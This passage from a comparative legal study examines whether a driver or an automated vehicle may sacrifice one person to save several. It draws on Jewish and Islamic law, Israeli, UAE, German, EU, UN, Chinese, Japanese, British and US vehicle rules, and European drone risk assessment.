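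The Tosefta, a companion to the Mishnah, describes attackers who threaten to kill a whole group of Jews unless the group hands over one person to be killed. All must die rather than hand anyone over. But if the attackers name a particular person, as King David's general named the rebel Sheba ben Bichri, the group may surrender him. In the third century, Rabbi Yochanan applied this exception to anyone the attackers named, while his colleague Resh Lakish required that the person already deserve death, as Sheba did. The medieval jurist Maimonides followed Resh Lakish and added that rabbis should not advise people to use the exception. In a story from the Jerusalem Talmud, a rabbi saves the town of Lydda by persuading a wanted man to give himself up. The prophet Elijah, who used to visit the rabbi, stops coming and later tells him that the pious should not rely on the exception.

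The Tosefta's rule is stricter than anything in the English cases, because the person the group protects will die with the others anyway. The argument that nobody's blood is redder than another's does not explain the rule, since refusing saves nobody. One commentator on Maimonides suggested as a reason that the attackers might change their minds. Abraham Isaac Kook, chief rabbi in Palestine under British rule, argued that people can only estimate that many lives are worth more than one, and that nobody may take a life on the basis of an estimate.

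Michael Abraham, an Israeli rabbi, explains the rule differently in the lecture series *Dilemmas in Matters of Human Life*. He points out that Maimonides placed it among the laws on sanctifying God's name instead of the laws on murder. On this reading, the rule forbids a community to give in to terror, so it does not apply to a runaway car, where nobody is making demands. Abraham leans towards saving the larger number, but concedes that most authorities do not share his approach.

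### The arrow

The case most like the country road one comes from Rabbi Avrohom Yeshaya Karelitz (died 1953), known by the title of his books, the Chazon Ish. In it, an arrow is flying towards many people. Someone can deflect it, but it will then kill one person standing to the side, who would otherwise have lived.

The Chazon Ish thought that deflecting an arrow away from many people and toward one might differ from handing a person over to killers. Deflecting the arrow is in itself a rescue, and it would be the same act if nobody were standing to the side. Handing someone over is in itself cruel, and it saves the others only because the killers happened to demand it. He wrote that in the arrow case people should perhaps minimize the loss of life. His distinction resembles the doctrine of double effect.

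He then raised a point against his own suggestion. At the end of the Hebrew text in Sefaria's *Programing Cars to Kill*, he observed that someone who deflects the arrow kills with their own hands, while people who surrender a victim leave the killing to others. He knew of sources that sometimes allowed surrender but of none that allowed direct killing, and thought such killing might be forbidden. Avrahamov (2023), in *אלגוריתם הלכתי ו"אתי" לרכב אוטונומי*, a study of Jewish law and automated vehicles, lists him as permitting the deflection, which is more than the text supports.

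The case may have started with a real driver. In *Self Driving Cars*, the American rabbi Jachter passes on a report that a Haifa taxi driver whose brakes had failed steered away from a group, killed one person instead, and asked the Chazon Ish whether he had done right. In another version, a bus driver steered off the road and died.

Eliezer Waldenberg, a Jerusalem rabbi who wrote widely on medical questions, rejected the suggestion outright. He held that a person must remain passive if nobody can tell whose blood is redder, even when there are many people on one side, and he expressly applied this rule to a driver heading for a crowd. Asher Weiss, a contemporary Israeli authority, also finds it hard to see why the "nature" of an act matters if the person's own force kills someone. He considers whether the Chazon Ish could have meant holding a shield over the crowd, so that the arrow bounces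 off and hits the other person. That would cause the death only indirectly, whereas a driver's car kills the person directly.

Other rabbis argue from the law on floods. A landowner who sees water coming may block it, even if it then runs onto a neighbour's field, but once it has entered his own field he may not divert it onto the neighbour's. According to Avrahamov, the nineteenth-century rabbi Meir Auerbach took this to mean that a person may shut out a danger but may not redirect the dangerous thing itself. On that reading, steering a car into someone is forbidden. A later author, Perlmutter, thought the test was whether the harm had already arrived. The car has not yet reached the crowd, so on his reasoning the driver may turn it. Waldenberg refused to draw any conclusion about killing from a rule about property. His position seems safer, since the flood rule can support both answers.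 Avrahamov concludes that a human driver should not steer towards the one person while the dispute remains open.

Rabbi Shaul Yisraeli followed the strict view in the early 1980s, when a building full of Israeli soldiers collapsed in Tyre, Lebanon. A few survivors were trapped on the upper floors and a larger group below. Rescuers could reach the larger group in time only by destroying the upper floors and killing the people there. Yisraeli ruled that they must not do this, even if they would cause the deaths only indirectly. Jachter recounts that the rescuers saved the few at the top but were too late to save the others.

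### Staying on course and shared danger

Jewish law favors saving the larger group when doing so doesn't require killing anyone. Jachter writes that a doctor who can reach either ten people on one street or two on another should go to the ten. German criminal law would let the doctor choose either group.

Authorities disagree about whether one person may be killed to save others when all of them are already in danger. Suppose a car is about to hit five people and the driver can steer so that it hits only one of them. German law allows this, but J. David Bleich, an American rabbi and law professor, forbids it because the driver would still be actively killing someone. Weiss would allow it. Their disagreement goes back to the childbirth case and whether a baby may be killed during delivery if both mother and baby would otherwise die. Some authorities allowed this. Jachter reports that Moshe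 Feinstein, a leading American authority, permitted an operation to separate conjoined twins who would otherwise both die, so Abraham is too sweeping in saying that all authorities forbid it.

If the rule is to remain passive, a driver needs to know what counts as passive. Medieval commentators held that if attackers are about to throw a person onto a baby, that person need not give up their own life to prevent it, because they are not acting. Jachter applies this to a driver who must either hit a pedestrian or leave the road and die. The driver may carry on if the road is straight, but must not turn the wheel to follow a curve into the pedestrian, even though the driver will die.

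This could reverse the result on the country road. If the road has straightened out by the time the car sees the two people, braking in lane is the passive course. If the road still bends to the left, the car would cross the footpath by going straight on and must steer further left to stay in its lane. Following the lane is then the act that kills two people. A rule based on passivity must therefore define the default path, because the lane is not always the obvious choice.

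Fault also matters. A research institute that Weiss heads holds that a pedestrian who had no right to be in the road cannot require a driver or bystander to die for them. This resembles the Chinese argument that people who create a danger should bear it.

None of these rulings automatically settles what a programmer may do. Bleich forbids the swerve but would allow someone to write software in advance that preserves the most lives, and so would Weiss's institute. Jachter (2021) reports in *Self-Driving Cars* that Yona Reiss, another American rabbi, objects that nobody may build a machine to do what they may not do themselves.

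### Necessity and the sinking ship

The Islamic doctrine of necessity, *darura*, is based on Quranic verses that allow a starving person to eat forbidden meat. Jurists generalised these into the maxim that necessity makes forbidden things lawful, and then restricted it. A person may do only as much as the emergency requires, and may not remove one harm by causing an equal one. The Ottoman civil code of the 1870s added that necessity does not cancel another person's rights, so a starving man who takes someone else's loaf must pay for it.

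The common view in Islamic law is that necessity never permits killing an innocent person. The standard case is again a man who faces death unless he kills someone else. The Sunni schools agree that he must refuse, but they differ on whether to punish him if he kills. Shafi'i jurists generally held both him and the person who threatened him liable to retribution, while Abu Hanifa, the founder of another school, would have punished only the person who made the threat. Like the excuse in German law, Abu Hanifa's rule spares the man punishment but still treats the killing as wrong.

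The theologian and jurist al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, considered cases involving larger numbers. In one, an enemy army advances behind a line of Muslim prisoners and will overrun the country and kill everyone, including the prisoners, unless the defenders shoot through them. Al-Ghazali thought the defenders could shoot if the need was vital, the outcome certain and the whole community at stake. In another, a ship will sink with everyone on board unless the passengers throw one person into the sea. He thought they may not do this, because the deaths of a limited number of people are different from the destruction of all Muslims. Nothing marks out one passenger as the victim either, and he found no basis in the law for choosing one by lot. He gave the same answer about starving people who want to eat one of their group.

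Jonah is the obvious counterexample to the rule against throwing a passenger overboard to save the others, since in the Quran he draws lots on a loaded ship and loses. Later jurists replied that this applied only to Jonah. Maliki writers report that al-Lakhmi, an eleventh-century jurist of their school, allowed passengers to draw lots, and that some of his colleagues accused him of breaking the consensus. Passengers should throw cargo overboard first.

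Al-Ghazali's position is strict because it applies even when everyone on the ship will drown if nobody acts. He treats the survival of a whole community as a separate question, which the German judges left open in 2006. No road accident comes close to threatening that.

### The lesser harm on the road

Another maxim, that a person should commit the lesser of two conflicting harms to avoid the greater, seems to favour the swerve. The South African scholar Sedick discusses it in *May One Commit Lesser Harm to Prevent Greater Harm?*, a reply to a question about diverting a trolley. He cites a medieval report of consensus on the principle and illustrates it with the Prophet's order not to interrupt a Bedouin who was urinating in the mosque, since stopping him would have caused more trouble. But Sedick also quotes a classical warning that the maxim holds in general but not in every situation,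 and he stresses the prohibition on unjust killing and does not give permission to divert the trolley.

In *A Feasibility Study of Programmer Use of Necessity as a Defense*, three criminal lawyers in Tehran, Elham, Barzegar and Ameri Sani (2021), extend the maxim, using necessity to try to relieve programmers of criminal responsibility. In their example, a driverless car obeying every traffic rule meets three people crossing the road beneath a footbridge, while one person is walking on the pavement. They connect the maxim with the "lesser of two evils" in American law, and accept that the maxim applies only if no course of action avoids both harms. Iran's penal code has an article on necessity, but it also provides that duress does not permit murder, which makes the defense harder to argue when the car is certain to kill someone.

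The maxim gives no measure of harm. A jurist who counts deaths will prefer one death to three, but another can accept the same maxim and hold that deliberately killing an innocent person is the greater evil, as al-Ghazali's ruling on the ship implies. Badāt, in *Killing Someone to be Saved from Death in an Accident*, holds that a pedestrian should not destroy an oncoming car and its driver even to save himself.

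Much of the Islamic writing on automated vehicles, including *Legal liability for self-driving car accidents* (Beltagy, 2024) and *Autonomous Vehicles and Tortious Liability*, is about compensation rather than whether one person may be sacrificed for many. Classical Islamic law requires blood money, a payment to the victim's family, even for an accidental killing. A driver who brakes, stays in lane and still kills two people may therefore owe two payments without having done anything forbidden.

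Jewish and Islamic law lead to similar results for a human driver, though the Islamic entries on shared danger are inferences from the ship case and the maxim.

| What the driver does | Jewish law | Islamic law |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves into a safe walker to save several people | Forbidden for most authorities; the Chazon Ish left it open | Forbidden on the common view; the lesser-harm maxim offers a contrary argument |
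| Brakes and stays on course | Required on the strict view, if staying on course is truly passive | Allowed, though blood money may be due |
| Steers so that the car hits only one of the people it was about to hit | Weiss allows it, Bleich forbids it | The maxim supports it; the ship case counts against it |
| Steers from a larger group in the road to a smaller one | Forbidden if passivity is the rule; allowed if deflection is a rescue | The maxim supports it, since somebody will be hit either way; the ban on choosing a victim counts against it |

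### The penal codes of Israel and the Emirates

An Israeli court would start from section 34K of the Penal Law of 1977, which took its present form in a 1994 reform. Under that section, a person is not criminally liable for an act that was immediately necessary to save anyone's life, liberty, body or property from a real danger of serious harm, if there was no other way. Section 34P also requires the act to have been reasonable in the circumstances. A driver whose wrongful conduct led to the emergency can lose the defence, and people with a duty to face the danger cannot use it. The text has no exception for killing and does not mention the number of lives saved, so a driver who kills one person to save several could at least raise the defence.

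Religious law has only a small formal role in Israel. Rabbinical courts decide marriage and divorce among Jews but have no jurisdiction over crime. A 1980 statute requires judges to consult the principles of Jewish law and heritage when legislation, precedent and analogy leave a question unanswered, but it hardly applies here because Section 34K supplies a rule. A judge deciding whether a swerve was "reasonable" may still cite what the rabbis wrote about the arrow, as Israeli judges sometimes cite Jewish law in other fields. Those writings do not bind the court.

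The United Arab Emirates, where Abu Dhabi has had commercial driverless taxis since late 2025, gives religious law a larger role. The necessity article in its 2021 federal penal code frees a person from liability for an offence they had to commit to protect anyone's life or property from grave and imminent danger. The person must not have caused the danger of their own will or had another way to prevent it, and the offence must be proportionate. Like the Israeli section, the article does not exclude killing. But the code's first article applies Islamic law to crimes punishable by retribution or blood money, which include intentional killing. A driver who wrecks a parked car to save a child can rely on the necessity article alone, but one who knowingly kills a pedestrian may also be judged under the religious rule against taking an innocent life. A court could use that rule to decide what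 "proportionate" means.

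## What do the rules written for automated vehicles and drones require?

Since 2017, governments have written rules for driving software, so engineers no longer have to rely only on laws about drivers, captains and shipwrecked sailors. Germany and the European Union forbid cars from ranking people by age, sex or similar features. Most of the rules don't specify whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting two. A manufacturer has to look for the answer in general wording about reducing risk or not causing collisions, and in each country's criminal law.

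### Germany's Ethics Commission and the 2021 statute

The Ethics Commission that advised the German transport ministry published twenty rules for automated and connected driving in June 2017. The rules are non-binding recommendations, although parliament later turned parts of them into law.

Rule 7 gives priority to protecting human life. Manufacturers must program their systems, as far as technology allows, to accept harm to animals or damage to property if that prevents injury to people. For example, a car that has to hit either a cyclist or a deer should hit the deer. Section 34 of the Criminal Code leads to the same result for a human driver.

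Rule 8 concerns choices between one life and another. The Commission thought these choices depend too much on the particular situation, including people's unpredictable behaviour, for anyone to standardise them or program an ethically unquestionable answer. It accepted that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court makes that judgement afterwards, when it knows the circumstances, and the Commission doubted that a programmer could turn it into a general rule beforehand. It wanted an independent public agency to evaluate the lessons from accidents. Rule 8 gives little guidance for the country road case, where the planner has to take one path or the other.

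Rule 9 is more definite. It has four parts, and parliament adopted only the first in clear terms.

| Part of rule 9 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| No distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution | Law since 2021, in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act |
| No offsetting of victims against one another | Not in section 1e |
| General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | Not in section 1e, which has only a general duty to avoid and reduce harm |
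| People who help to create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people | Not in section 1e; a 2022 decree covers part of it |

The second and third parts are hard to combine, and the Commission's own members disagreed about how much the third permits. Perhaps it allows manufacturers to reduce the number of injuries only if nobody can tell in advance who will be worse off. Better brakes and slowing down near schools would then qualify. A rule to swerve whenever that lowers expected deaths is also a general program that reduces injuries, but it offsets the walker against the two people in the lane every time the car applies it.

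Section 1e has been in force since July 2021 and lists what a driverless vehicle must be able to do. The vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system may not apply any "further" weighting based on personal characteristics. The word "further" seems to refer back to the priority for human life, the only ranking in the section.

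These rules don't settle whether the car on the country road should swerve. The priority for human life doesn't help, because lives are at risk either way, and the car can count two people and one without knowing anyone's age. The duty to reduce harm may even seem to favour swerving. The German parliament probably didn't need to repeat the ban on weighing lives, because it follows from the constitution. But because section 1e omits the ban, an official who checks a vehicle against it finds no item about the number of people at risk, so software that minimises expected deaths could pass every item on the list and still kill someone unlawfully.

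The 2022 decree, which supplies the technical details, forbids the system to rank the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of its occupants. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, has explained that a government might want such a rule because buyers may prefer a car that puts their own safety first, so competition between manufacturers could produce cars that are worse for the public as a whole.

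The decree does not go as far as the last part of rule 9. Suppose a car with one passenger is about to hit a fallen tree. Braking gives the passenger a 40% chance of dying, and swerving onto the footpath gives a walker the same chance. If outsiders rank no lower than occupants, the two risks are equal and the decree does not determine which to choose. The last part of rule 9 would favour the walker, because the passenger helped to create the risk by travelling in the car.

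Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), most of them control engineers in Braunschweig, want statutes to give developers enough legal certainty and not to demand what is technically impossible. The ban on personal characteristics fits these aims well, since a planner that never estimates anyone's age cannot use it to weigh lives. The duty to "reduce harm" gives developers little certainty because it doesn't specify whose harm to reduce or how to add it up.

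### What the European Union requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for type approval, the official certification that a vehicle model needs before anyone may sell it. The regulation is in force but covers only vehicles that drive in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park, so it excludes private cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

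The regulation has two provisions on dilemmas, and both resemble the German ones. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not apply "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". It also may not subordinate the protection of people outside the vehicle to the protection of people inside. The regulation does not mention uninvolved people or the number of people at risk.

A third provision is harder to apply. The strategy for avoiding or softening a collision "should" take account of the vulnerability of the road users involved. The regulation's examples of vulnerable road users are pedestrians and cyclists, so presumably a car may treat a cyclist as more likely to die in a collision than someone inside a van. But an eighty-year-old is also more likely to die than a thirty-year-old. A planner that estimated each pedestrian's chance of death as accurately as possible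 would steer towards the younger one, even though it had not been programmed to value older people more. To comply with the ban on using personal characteristics, the planner has to judge vulnerability by how people are travelling, without considering their age or other physical traits.

In an emergency, the regulation requires the vehicle to brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and to "minimise risks to safety" for occupants and other road users. The wording allows two readings of the country road case: an engineer could conclude that the vehicle should swerve to minimise expected deaths, and a German lawyer that it should brake to protect the walker.

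The regulation does not specify how much traffic law a car may break to save someone. It requires the system to follow the traffic rules of the country where it operates, such as the ban on driving on footpaths, but that requirement is in the chapter on normal driving. The chapter on emergencies mentions traffic rules only for the hazard lights. Still, it would be odd if an emergency suspended all other traffic law.

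The regulation adds together the risks to different people in one place. It defines an "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk, to occupants and other road users, that is higher than with a human driver in a comparable service. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians and cyclists over a certain distance, and an automated fleet kills 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians and cyclists over the same distance. The overall risk is lower because total deaths fall from 100 to 70, but people outside the cars are worse off. An authority could reject the fleet for putting occupants' safety above that of people outside, but it would have to show that the design caused the shift in risk.

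It may also struggle to find out which options a car's planner evaluated. The regulation requires the system to record when emergency operation starts and ends and whether it detected a collision, along with the reason, time, position and software version. It does not require a record of the trajectories that the planner rejected. An investigator could therefore establish that the car braked and hit two people without learning whether the planner had evaluated steering onto the footpath.

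In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules but left the provisions on dilemmas unchanged. Until then, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of a type per year. The amendment is a step towards allowing unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. At 30 km/h, the car on the country road would have stopped in less than 5 metres. When the speed limit is this low, regulators can require that a car never hit anyone, so they have little need for a rule on choosing between victims.

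### When a car may leave its lane

The most specific rule on swerving is in Regulation 157 of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum includes countries from every continent. The regulation covers systems that drive a car in its lane while a human driver remains available to take over. Drivers may switch these systems on only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The maximum speed is 130 km/h. The treaty record of the United Nations (2020) shows that the regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, including the EU, Britain and Japan but not the United States or China.

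Under the January 2023 version, a car that faces an imminent collision must brake, and it may cross a lane marking to avoid the collision only if four conditions are met. Crossing must be at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users. The car must have enough information about what is in front of, beside and behind it. It must not cause a collision with anyone in its new path. It must not force a vehicle in the other lane to slow down unmanageably. Later amendments, most recently in January 2026, may have changed details.

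Suppose an automated car is approaching two people standing beside a broken-down car on a motorway, and a motorcyclist is riding in the next lane. The first condition alone would permit the automated car to hit the motorcyclist if that reduced the total danger, but the third condition forbids it, even if ten people were standing beside the broken-down car. The regulation has no explicit rule on numbers of people, but it makes the numbers irrelevant whenever leaving the lane would mean hitting somebody else. This is close to the German position on uninvolved people, and an engineer can apply it without knowing any criminal law.

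The third condition doesn't define how likely a collision must be before the car counts as causing one. If moving over has a 2% chance of clipping the motorcyclist and avoids a 90% chance of killing the two people, an engineer who reads the condition strictly would keep the car in its lane, while one who reads it loosely would let it move over. The condition also doesn't apply when the car can choose between two paths within its own lane.

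Regulation 157 also marks off the collisions that nobody expects the car to avoid. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the EU's research centre, describes two models that reproduce how a driver reacts to an emergency on a motorway. If the model driver would have avoided the crash, the system must avoid it too. If not, the system only has to make the crash less severe. For a vehicle that cuts in ahead at a lower speed, the regulation requires the car to avoid a collision only if

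$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{rel}}{2\times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

TTC is the time until the vehicles would touch if neither changed speed, and v_rel is the difference between their speeds. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for a short delay before the brakes take effect. If the difference is 10 m/s (36 km/h), the threshold is about 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of nearly 12 metres. For the manufacturer to be required to avoid a collision, the other vehicle must also have been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 seconds. Below the threshold, a crash may count as unpreventable and a dilemma could arise, but the formula does not determine which of two collisions the car should choose.

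### The new UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the same forum approved the first worldwide rules for vehicles that need no driver at all. There are two: Regulation 185, for countries with type approval, and a parallel technical regulation that also suits countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to the depositary notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, Regulation 185 is still a draft. The parties have six months to object, and it will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had incorrectly put its entry into force roughly a month away.

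The new rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than Regulation 157 does. A manufacturer must present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It must then monitor and report what happens on the road. According to UN News, the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and comply with traffic rules.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, quotes two requirements on collisions from the parallel text as it stood in January. The system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to "mitigate its severity". Neither Sidley nor UN News mentions any rule on personal characteristics, the number of people involved, or how to treat occupants and people outside the vehicle.

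On the country road, the first requirement favours braking, because a car that leaves its lane and hits a walker has plainly caused a collision. If it brakes in its lane and still hits two people standing there, there is at least an argument that they caused the collision. That argument fails if the car took a blind bend too fast, but then both paths violate the requirement, so it doesn't help choose between them. The second requirement applies to the severity of one collision. A car can comply by braking harder or by turning so that a pedestrian strikes a softer part of the bonnet. The requirement's wording doesn't cover the choice between hitting two people and hitting one.

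Officials are now writing guidance to accompany the regulation, which was on the agenda of the forum's November 2026 session (UNECE, 2026). Some proposals would reintroduce national differences. In *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK proposes that manufacturers explain how they apply the standard of a competent and careful driver, "accounting for national specificities". A careful driver in Germany doesn't kill a pedestrian to save two people, though one in New York might have a defence for doing so. The proposal was probably about matters such as local driving habits, but its wording is broad enough to include this legal difference.

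GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to add children and animals to safety-relevant object examples* would list both because they can't be expected to respond predictably to vehicles and traffic rules. This is compatible with a ban on considering personal characteristics. A car that slows down because a child might run into the road is predicting behaviour before anyone is in danger. It would violate the ban only if, once a crash was unavoidable, it spared a child because it was programmed to value a child's life more.

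Whether to count animals as road users has been harder to settle. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that an expert from Sentient Futures wanted to include them in the definition of "other road user". Some delegates asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. If dogs counted as road users, a rule against colliding with road users would protect a dog as much as a child in an emergency, unless the text also contained an exception like rule 7 of the German Ethics Commission, which lets a car hit an animal to avoid injuring a person.

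### China and Japan

In July 2025, China published ethical guidelines for research and development in driving automation. The guidelines, from the national committee on the ethics of science and technology, advise developers but don't set conditions for approval. They put human life and safety first, so a vehicle should hit a parked car rather than a person. They also call for fairness, which counts against ranking people by age or status. Neither principle provides a formula for comparing harm to one person with harm to three, so Chinese developers are left with the scholarly dispute over article 21 of the Criminal Law.

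China's 2026 safety standard for automated driving systems is closer to the UN rules. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) is a record of the January session at which experts finished the UN draft. At that session, the Chinese delegate described a national regulation, still in preparation, that builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions. The record mentions no rule for dilemmas among those provisions.

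Japan has allowed driverless services since an amendment to its Road Traffic Act took effect in April 2023, and operators need a permit from the prefectural authorities. In its 2018 safety guidance, the transport ministry asks manufacturers to ensure that their systems cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable injury accidents. Regulation 157 has almost the same wording. The guidance does not cover what a car should do when an accident is not preventable. This omission has a different effect in Japan than in Germany because it leaves the question to a penal code that accepts harm equal to the harm averted.

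### Britain's safety principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the British government authorise a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act does not define how safely the vehicle must drive, but it requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles should aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer overall. The government collected evidence on the principles in 2025 and plans to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

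Neither aim deals with dilemmas. The first depends on how people think a careful driver would behave, and English criminal law suggests that such a driver would not deliberately run over a pedestrian. The second concerns total harm across the country and, taken alone, would support a rule that reduces total deaths. The Act does not rank the two aims if they conflict.

In a joint report that contributed to the Act, the English and Scottish law commissions considered several possible safety standards, including that a vehicle be safer than the average driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. They also discussed "equity in the distribution of risk", which addresses the problem of a fleet that saves its occupants at the expense of pedestrians. The Act's two aims don't mention such equity, but ministers could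 still include it in the principles.

At an official workshop in York in November 2019, twenty people from universities, industry and government discussed whether automated vehicles should detect and act on the characteristics that British equality law protects, such as age, disability and race. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which organised the workshop, reports that they concluded the necessary sensing was not yet technically feasible. That made a ban less urgent, but it is a weak reason for leaving one out of the rules. Software that estimates a pedestrian's age from a camera image is much easier to imagine now than it was in 2019, and a manufacturer might add it just to predict who will step off the kerb.

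### American rules

The United States came close to asking manufacturers for an explicit emergency decision rule. In September 2016 the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, published a voluntary policy on automated vehicles with a section on ethics. The agency noted that when the safety of different people conflicts, a car's programming affects the outcome, even if its makers did not intend it to. It said manufacturers should decide consciously how to resolve such conflicts and develop their algorithms openly, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. It did not recommend any particular resolution. NHTSA replaced the policy a year later and removed the section on ethics.

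Sidley reported in March 2026 that there was still no federal rule for automated driving systems comparable to the European one. The existing federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and they mostly concern equipment. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of these standards apply to unconventional designs, such as vehicles without a steering wheel. Such research can determine whether a car needs a brake pedal, but it cannot settle driving decisions such as when the car should leave its lane.

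NHTSA also asked for public comments on the UN draft. Its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that votes for the text is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of it. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not turn the text into binding law. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would replace the states' separate rules with a clearer federal framework.

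State laws deal mainly with permits, insurance and police access. Arizona and Texas, for example, require a driverless car to be able to obey traffic law and stop safely if its system fails. California has a stricter permit system. None of the three has a rule for choosing between people in an unavoidable crash. An American manufacturer therefore depends on each state's necessity statutes and product liability law, which support different decisions in the country road case.

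### Drones and the people below them

European drone rules explicitly consider the number of people in danger. An operator who wants to exceed the limits for simple, low-risk flights must assess the risk before flying, usually with a method called SORA (specific operations risk assessment). An international group of aviation authorities developed SORA, and the EU's aviation safety agency adopted the current version, 2.5, in 2025. The underlying EU regulation has applied since the end of 2020.

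The method starts with the drone's size and speed and the density of people on the ground. For a drone up to 3 metres across that flies no faster than 35 metres per second, the ground risk classes are as follows.

| People per square kilometre | Initial ground risk class |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 3 |
| Fewer than 50 | 4 |
| Fewer than 500 | 5 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 6 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 7 |

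The class goes up by one each time the density goes up tenfold. The higher the class, the more the operator has to prove about the drone's reliability and the crew's training. Operators can lower the class, for example with a parachute or by flying at night when the streets are empty. If the class is still above 7, they cannot use this procedure.

The reasoning behind the classes is a calculation of expected deaths:

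$$E = \lambda \times A \times D \times p$$

E is the expected number of deaths per flight hour, λ is the rate at which the drone goes out of control, A is the area it would strike, D is the density of people, and p is the chance that a person in that area dies. Suppose a drone goes out of control once in 10,000 hours and would strike 10 square metres, killing anyone there. It would kill one person in about 2 million flight hours over a district with 500 people per square kilometre, and one in about 200,000 over a city with 5,000 per square kilometre. The method's target is no more than one death per million flight hours, so the operator may fly over the district but would need a drone that goes out of control a fifth as often to fly over the city.

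This method counts lives. If a delivery company can fly over either a village or a few farms, the method favours the route over the farms, although each farmer counts as much as each villager and is no more involved in the delivery. A planner that swerved on the country road to reduce expected deaths would be making the same calculation.

But approving a route differs from killing the walker in two ways that matter in German law. First, the risk to each person is minute, and German law accepts small risks to bystanders for purposes much less important than saving a life, such as ordinary driving. Second, nobody on the ground is singled out to die. The drone will probably never crash, and neither the operator nor the authority can know in advance whom it would hit if it did. The Federal Constitutional Court's judgment on hijacked aircraft concerned the deliberate killing of particular people,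 so it does not forbid planning a flight over fields.

The distinction is harder to draw once something goes wrong in the air. If a drone's motor fails and its software has ten seconds to choose where to come down, it could use the population map from the flight plan to head for a car park instead of a crowded street. If a camera shows one attendant in the car park, the software is using the map as an emergency decision rule, and the attendant is in the same position as the walker. European rules require operators to have emergency procedures and to keep a failing drone inside a defined area, but they don't cover this choice. EU law restricts flights over "uninvolved persons", meaning people who are not taking part in the operation or do not know the operator's safety instructions, but it doesn't distinguish among them when the drone is certain to hit somebody.

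### The four questions compared

In the table, "silent" means the rule does not address the point, and "none reported" means published accounts of the rule do not address the point.

| Rule | Personal characteristics | Numbers of people | Occupants against outsiders | Uninvolved people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission, 2017 (not binding) | No distinction allowed | No offsetting; general reduction of injuries may be justifiable | No separate rule | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice them |
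| German statute of 2021 and decree of 2022 | No weighting | Silent | Outsiders must not rank lower | Silent |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No weighting | Silent | Outsiders must not rank lower | Silent |
| UN Regulation 157 | Silent | Silent | Silent | A car that leaves its lane must not hit anyone in its new path |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported beyond the duty not to cause a collision |
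| China's guidelines of 2025 (not binding) | General principle of fairness | No formula | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| China's 2026 safety standard | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Britain's Act of 2024 | Silent | Silent, apart from the aim of safer roads overall | Silent | Silent |
| Japan's guidance of 2018 (not binding) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
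| US federal vehicle standards; Arizona, California and Texas law | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| EU drone rules | Silent | Counted before the flight, through population density | No occupants | Limits on flying over them; silent on choosing between them |

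## Does programming a choice in advance change its legality?

Courts apply the necessity defense to one person's act after the event, when they know who died, what the person could see and how long that person had to decide. An engineer who writes an emergency decision rule knows none of this. The rule will run in every car in the fleet, and the emergency may never happen.

An engineer who programs the choice in advance isn't under pressure, so can't use a defence meant for people who panic. But the engineer also doesn't choose a particular victim. Some lawyers think a rule that lowers everyone's risk in advance can be lawful even if the same swerve by a human driver would not be. Germans have debated this the most, because their country's ban on weighing lives against each other restricts manufacturers the most.

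### Why an excuse cannot be programmed

If a German court declines to punish a driver who killed a pedestrian to save a busload of strangers, that doesn't make it lawful for a manufacturer to program its cars to do the same. The court has only excused the driver, and the killing is still unlawful. Such a car would repeat an unlawful act in every similar emergency, and an authority could hardly approve it.

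The excuse doesn't cover the engineer either. Section 35 of the Criminal Code requires a present danger to the person who acts or to someone close to them. An engineer writing the software faces no such danger, and neither does an owner who picks a setting that favours passengers. The unwritten excuse for people who sacrifice a few to save many doesn't require a personal stake, but it does require a tragic conflict that the person could not escape. The criminal lawyer Wörner (2019), in *Der Weichensteller 4.0* ("The Switchman 4.0"), argues that this excuse fails too, because programmers do not have to choose between people while in distress.

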